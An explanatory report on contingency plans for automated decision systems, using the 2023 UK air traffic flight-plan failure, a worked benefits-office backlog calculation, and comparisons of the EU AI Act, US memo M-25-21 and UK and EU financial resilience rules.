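On 28 August 2023, a public holiday, the software that processes flight plans for UK air traffic control stopped working. The software followed fixed rules and used no AI. NATS, the company that runs it, had a backup system and a manual fallback. The CAA's *Independent Review of NATS (En Route) Plc’s Flight Planning System Failure* (2024), which the aviation regulator commissioned, reconstructs the fault:

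1. An airline filed a valid plan for a flight from Los Angeles to Paris.
2. Eurocontrol, which distributes flight plans in Europe, added extra waypoints (named points along the route) as usual and sent the plan to NATS.
3. The NATS software looked for the waypoint where the aircraft would leave UK airspace. It rejected two candidates because they were not in the airline's original plan.
4. It then tried DVL, the code for Deauville in France. The original plan did contain DVL, but there it meant Devil's Lake in North Dakota.
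5. The aircraft therefore seemed to leave UK airspace long before entering it. The software disconnected itself to avoid sending corrupt data to controllers.
6. The backup took over, received the same plan and disconnected itself too.

All this took about 20 seconds. The backup had its own power supply, data feed and equipment room, which would have helped if the hardware had failed. But it ran the same software, so it could not protect against a software fault.

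NATS had specified that the software must cope with duplicate codes, but the manufacturer, Frequentis Comsoft, missed that requirement when it wrote the code. The software had since processed over 15 million flight plans without meeting this combination of circumstances. NATS could therefore infer little from the very low failure rate about how much disruption one failure could cause.

### Two hours of spare time, four hours to call the manufacturer

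Controllers had flight data stored for the next four hours, but aircraft keep changing speed, height and route, and staff now had to enter those changes by hand. NATS estimates that the changes become too numerous for manual entry after about two hours. Staff could process about 60 flight plans an hour, compared with the usual 700 to 800 in busy periods.

NATS therefore had to limit departures. Eurocontrol announced the first limit, 360 flights an hour, at 10:45, only 15 minutes before it took effect. The limit fell to 60 flights an hour at 12:20 and to 30 at 13:00. The inquiry later recommended that NATS give airlines and airports earlier notice of possible disruption (The Independent, 2024).

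Restarting the software did not help because a messaging system kept the problem flight plan at the front of its queue and resent it after every reconnection. The engineer who could perform a full restart was on call at home, tried to fix the fault remotely, and then took an hour and a half to reach the site. The engineers followed their escalation procedure and did not contact a design expert for more than three hours or the manufacturer for more than four. No single person was in charge of the incident.

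Frequentis Comsoft estimates that it found the solution within 30 minutes of being contacted. If NATS had called it in the first hour, the repair might have come before the manual fallback was overwhelmed. The diagnosis might have taken longer at that stage, because NATS engineers had already ruled out several causes by the time they called. But a rule to call the manufacturer after 30 minutes without a diagnosis would have taken very little effort to follow.

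NATS lifted the last restrictions at 18:03, but many people faced disruption to their journeys for days. The failure affected over 700,000 passengers. Travel Weekly's *Report issued into August 2023 bank holiday air traffic control meltdown* breaks this down into 300,000 with cancelled flights, 95,000 delayed by more than three hours and 300,000 with shorter delays. The review put the total cost at roughly £75 million to £100 million, including about £65 million for airlines.

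The fallback protected safety, and the review found no safety incidents that resulted directly from the failure. Protecting the timetable as well would have been expensive. NATS calculated that handling 80 per cent of the software's work by hand would take about 200 more staff, at £10.75 million a year. Even if those staff had prevented the whole loss, a failure this costly would have to happen every seven to nine years to justify the expense. NATS also expected more errors from manual entry on that scale, and the review panel accepted that full manual cover was not worthwhile.

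The panel did want more engineers on site at busy times. It also questioned why the backup had accepted a flight plan that had just stopped the main system, and Frequentis Comsoft agreed, with hindsight, that the design should have prevented this. NATS argued that stopping was the safest response because the software could not determine whether one plan was faulty or many. This is a good reason for stopping automatically, but it doesn't explain why engineers had no quick way to set one plan aside.

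### How many staff a fallback needs

A benefits office can tolerate delay better than air traffic control can, but claims accumulate while its software is off. Suppose an office receives 1,000 claims every working day. The software normally decides 800 and staff decide the other 200, although they could decide 300. The office then has to switch the software off for ten working days.

Backlog = 10 × (1,000 − 300) = 7,000 claims

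When the software returns, staff again have 200 new claims a day to decide, which leaves them time for 100 old ones.

Time to clear the backlog by hand = 7,000 ÷ 100 = 70 working days

If the repaired software can decide 80 per cent of the backlog, only 1,400 claims remain for staff, and they need 14 working days. The size of the team makes a large difference:

| Claims staff can decide a day | Backlog after ten days | Time to clear by hand | Time if software decides 80% |
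|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 6,000 | 30 days | 6 days |
| 300 | 7,000 | 70 days | 14 days |
| 250 | 7,500 | 150 days | 30 days |
| 200 | 8,000 | Never | Never |

If the office has capacity for 200 claims a day, it can never catch up after a stoppage, even though it looks perfectly efficient while the software works. Cutting capacity from 300 claims a day to 250 saves a sixth of the staff time but more than doubles the recovery time.

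The office can also use this calculation to set an impact tolerance. If it wants to clear any backlog by hand within 14 working days, the backlog cannot exceed 1,400 claims, so the office can do without the software for at most two days. For a longer stoppage, it would need to borrow staff or pay some claims provisionally and check them later.

Rechecking past decisions may take more work than clearing the backlog. Suppose the software made mistakes for 30 working days before anyone noticed, and decided 24,000 claims in that time. Rechecking them all at 100 a day would take 240 working days. If the records show which 5 per cent of those claims the fault affected, the office can recheck only those 1,200 in 12 days. The Department of Veterans Affairs could not narrow its recheck in this way for its faulty calculator.

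### Fallbacks that exist only on paper

In *The AI Resilience Gap* (2026), Shelby, a computer scientist at Oxford, argues that "a fallback that is documented but not resourced is not a control". Shelby is writing mainly about financial firms. A firm may list human staff as its protection against an AI failure after it has moved those staff elsewhere or they have lost the skill to work without the software.

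One of Shelby's examples is a bank that uses a chatbot for routine customer queries. The bank can manage without the chatbot as long as its call centre is large enough to handle those queries. But because the chatbot works well, the bank is tempted to shrink the call centre, and it may lose its fallback without anyone deciding to give it up. Another bank replaces its fixed rules for spotting suspicious payments with a learned model and then retires the rules, which leaves it with no fallback even if its contingency plan lists one.

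Will (2026), in *Keeping a human in the AI loop is ‘untenable’ due to cuts*, reported that an IT official at the US Department of Agriculture said they lacked the people to oversee AI. The official wasn't discussing emergency cover, but an agency that can't spare staff to check the software will probably also struggle to find staff to take over its work if it fails.

Shelby's paper is conceptual and does not measure how many firms have unstaffed fallbacks. The main objection to his argument is the expense of keeping staff for an emergency that may never come. The air traffic case shows that this objection is sometimes right, and that an organisation may reasonably choose a fallback that covers only the essentials. But spare staff need not be idle. The benefits office could have them decide a random sample of claims by hand, which would keep them in practice and provide a check on the software.

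### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act places most of its duties on "high-risk" systems, including many of those used in recruitment, policing and public benefits. Several articles require parts of a contingency plan:

- Article 14 requires a design that lets the person overseeing a system interrupt it with a stop button or something similar, bringing it to a halt in a safe state.
- Article 15 requires robustness. It says that providers may achieve this through redundancy, which may include backup or fail-safe plans.
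- Article 20 requires the provider to correct, withdraw, disable or recall a system that does not comply with the Act.
- Article 26 requires the organisation using a system to monitor it and keep its logs for at least six months. If the organisation has reason to think the system poses a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, it must suspend use and inform the provider and the authorities.
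- Article 73 requires the provider to report a serious incident within 15 days of learning of it. The limit is ten days for a death, and two days for a widespread infringement or a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure.

Article 73 also requires a provider to tell the authorities before it alters a system in a way that could affect a later investigation of an incident's cause.

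These articles do not require the organisation to have enough staff to take over the software's work. A benefits office could suspend its software promptly, let claims pile up and still comply, although other laws might require it to decide claims on time.

The amendments that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for uses listed in the Act, such as recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products, such as medical devices. According to the law firm Steptoe's *EU AI Act amendments enter into force*, the delay covers the first three sections of the Act's chapter on high-risk systems. Article 73 is outside that chapter, but it applies only to high-risk systems, and the rules for classifying them are among those postponed. There will therefore probably be few incident reports before December 2027.

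An organisation may also lack the information it needs to plan. In *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment*, Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues (2026) worked with staff at an Italian bank to turn the Act's requirements into questions for developers. They found that a company building a recruitment tool on another firm's language model is legally responsible for the tool, but may not get the technical details it needs to show that the tool complies. Shelby adds that a supplier may change its model without notice. A contract could require the supplier to give notice of changes and keep the previous version available for a time.

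### The April 2026 deadline for US agencies

The White House budget office (OMB) set rules for federal agencies' use of "high-impact" AI in memorandum M-25-21, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025). AI is high-impact if its output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights, safety or access to services.

If high-impact AI is not performing at "an appropriate level", the agency must have a plan to stop using it until the problem is fixed. Agencies must also test the AI before use, assess its impact, monitor it and train the staff who operate it. They must provide a fail-safe "when practicable" and human review and appeals "when appropriate". Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to document that they did all this, and were supposed to safely stop any use that did not comply. Small pilots are exempt, and an agency's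 chief AI officer can waive a requirement that would increase risk or seriously impede critical work.

FedScoop's *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready* describes what happened when its reporters asked 28 agencies about their progress:

| Agency | Position after the deadline |
|---|---|
| Veterans Affairs | Reported compliance for 90 high-impact uses; retired four others or moved them back to development |
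| Labor | Reported one high-impact use; paused or stopped any that fell short |
| NASA | Reported compliance for one use, but its own inventory listed monitoring and independent review as unfinished |
| State | Retired one use; listed no appeals process for the other two |
| Environmental Protection Agency | Reclassified one use as not high-impact; had not met every requirement for another |
| Energy | Reclassified two uses as not high-impact |
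| Homeland Security, Health and Human Services, Justice, Commerce, Transportation | Did not respond and had published no updated inventory |

The deadline evidently had some effect, since a few agencies withdrew systems. But the five departments that gave no update include some whose decisions matter most. Homeland Security, for instance, uses a face-matching app to identify people during law enforcement operations. Outsiders can't tell whether these departments did the work without publishing it.

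Even a complete inventory is weak evidence that an agency has a working plan, because agencies fill in the entries themselves and can record a fail-safe without ever having switched the system off.

Waivers were rare, and reclassification may be the easier way to avoid the requirements. It can be proper. For example, the Energy Department's two reclassified uses were general office assistants from Microsoft, which are unlikely to be the main basis for a decision about anyone's rights. Hiring is a harder case. FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use* (2026) reports that the government's personnel office told agencies in August that AI that helps evaluate applicants is probably not high-impact. That depends on how recruiters use it. If they interview only the ten applicants the software ranks highest, its ranking is in practice the main reason for rejecting everyone else.

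### Financial rules and the limits of counting downtime

Financial regulators assume that systems will fail. In the UK, the FCA and the PRA require firms to identify their important business services and set an impact tolerance for each one. Firms must then work out which people, suppliers and software each service depends on, and show that they could stay within the tolerance in a severe but plausible disruption. These duties have applied in full since 2025. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied to financial firms since January 2025, requires similar testing, as well as incident reports and checks on technology suppliers.

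A firm that sets a two-day tolerance for a payment service must show that it could restore payments within two days, by whatever means. This requirement makes an unstaffed fallback harder to hide, as long as the firm tests the fallback realistically.

Shelby's second criticism is that a limit based on downtime cannot detect a silent failure. In his example, a lender uses a model built for its existing customers. As the lender attracts a different kind of borrower, the model's decisions get worse, but it still processes every application on time. The lender never exceeds its tolerance for downtime because the service is never down. Shelby proposes that firms also set a tolerance for wrong outputs and treat the service as failed when wrong outputs exceed it.

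The invented benefits office could do this with a weekly sample. Suppose its software normally gets 2 per cent of decisions wrong. Each week, staff recheck 200 randomly chosen decisions, and the office stops the software if they find ten or more errors. At the normal error rate, staff would find four errors a week on average, and would find ten or more by chance about once every two and a half years. If the error rate rose to 8 per cent, they would find 16 on average, and the first weekly sample would have about a 96 per cent chance of triggering a stop. Staff have spare capacity to handle 100 decisions a day, and the checks would use 40 of those.

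This works only if staff can soon tell whether a decision was right. A benefits office often can, but a lender may wait years to learn whether a borrower repays. Until then, the lender can watch for changes in the kind of people who apply, and have staff examine a sample of applications from any new group. Shelby acknowledges that monitoring is also much harder when a firm uses someone else's model and cannot inspect how it works.

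### What each set of rules leaves out

| Part of a plan | EU AI Act | M-25-21 | UK and EU financial rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A risk to health, safety or rights, with no set level | Performance below "an appropriate level" | Impact tolerance for each important service (UK) |
| Power to stop | Stop button or similar control | Plan to discontinue use | Senior manager accountable for the service (UK) |
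| Fallback | Backup or fail-safe plan, as one option | Fail-safe "when practicable" | Whatever keeps the service within its tolerance (UK) |
| Notice | Report to authorities within 2, 10 or 15 days | None among the minimum practices | Incident reports (DORA) |
| Records | Logs kept for at least six months | Documentation, and traceability where possible | Map of what each service depends on |
| Repair for those harmed | Explanation of some decisions | Human review and appeal "when appropriate" | Left to other rules |
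| Test before restart | New assessment after a substantial modification | Reassessment after a significant modification | Tests against severe disruption, not tied to a restart |

None of the three requires an organisation to search its past decisions for people harmed by a fault. M-25-21's appeals come closest, but they depend on the person noticing the mistake. Robodebt recipients could appeal too, but the department went on using the formula.

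The two sets of AI rules also share a gap. M-25-21 excludes software that only follows rules written by people, and the introductory text of the AI Act does much the same, so neither would have applied to the Robodebt formula, the UK travel match or the air traffic software. The financial rules cover any technology that an important service depends on. This is more sensible, because people waiting for a payment need a fallback whether the software that failed was a learned model or a formula.

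### Does anyone rehearse?

There seems to be no published count of how many organisations rehearse for an AI failure. IAPP lists practising the plan among its basic questions but gives no figures, and M-25-21 does not include rehearsal in its minimum practices. UK financial firms must test their important services, and those tests may include AI. But if a firm's tolerance for disruption is only a time limit, it can pass without ever practising for a silent failure. The best evidence of regular practice comes from the American stock exchanges, which rehearse their trading halts four times a year.

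A rehearsal can be simple. The benefits office could switch off its software for half a day. In that time it would receive 500 claims and decide 150 of them, and staff could clear the other 350 in three and a half working days without the software. The office would learn whether its staff can decide 300 claims a day and still have access to the right records, and whether the deputy knows how to stop the system. Air traffic control can't take that risk with live flights, but NATS could practise on a simulator with a faulty flight plan and time how long its engineers take to reach the manufacturer.

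The office could practise for a silent failure by planting errors in the weekly sample, as in the tests of human reviewers, and seeing whether anyone stops the software.

Federal agencies already publish inventories of their AI systems. If they also listed when they last switched off each high-impact system as a test, and how much of its work staff could do without it, the public would have its first real evidence of which fallbacks exist.
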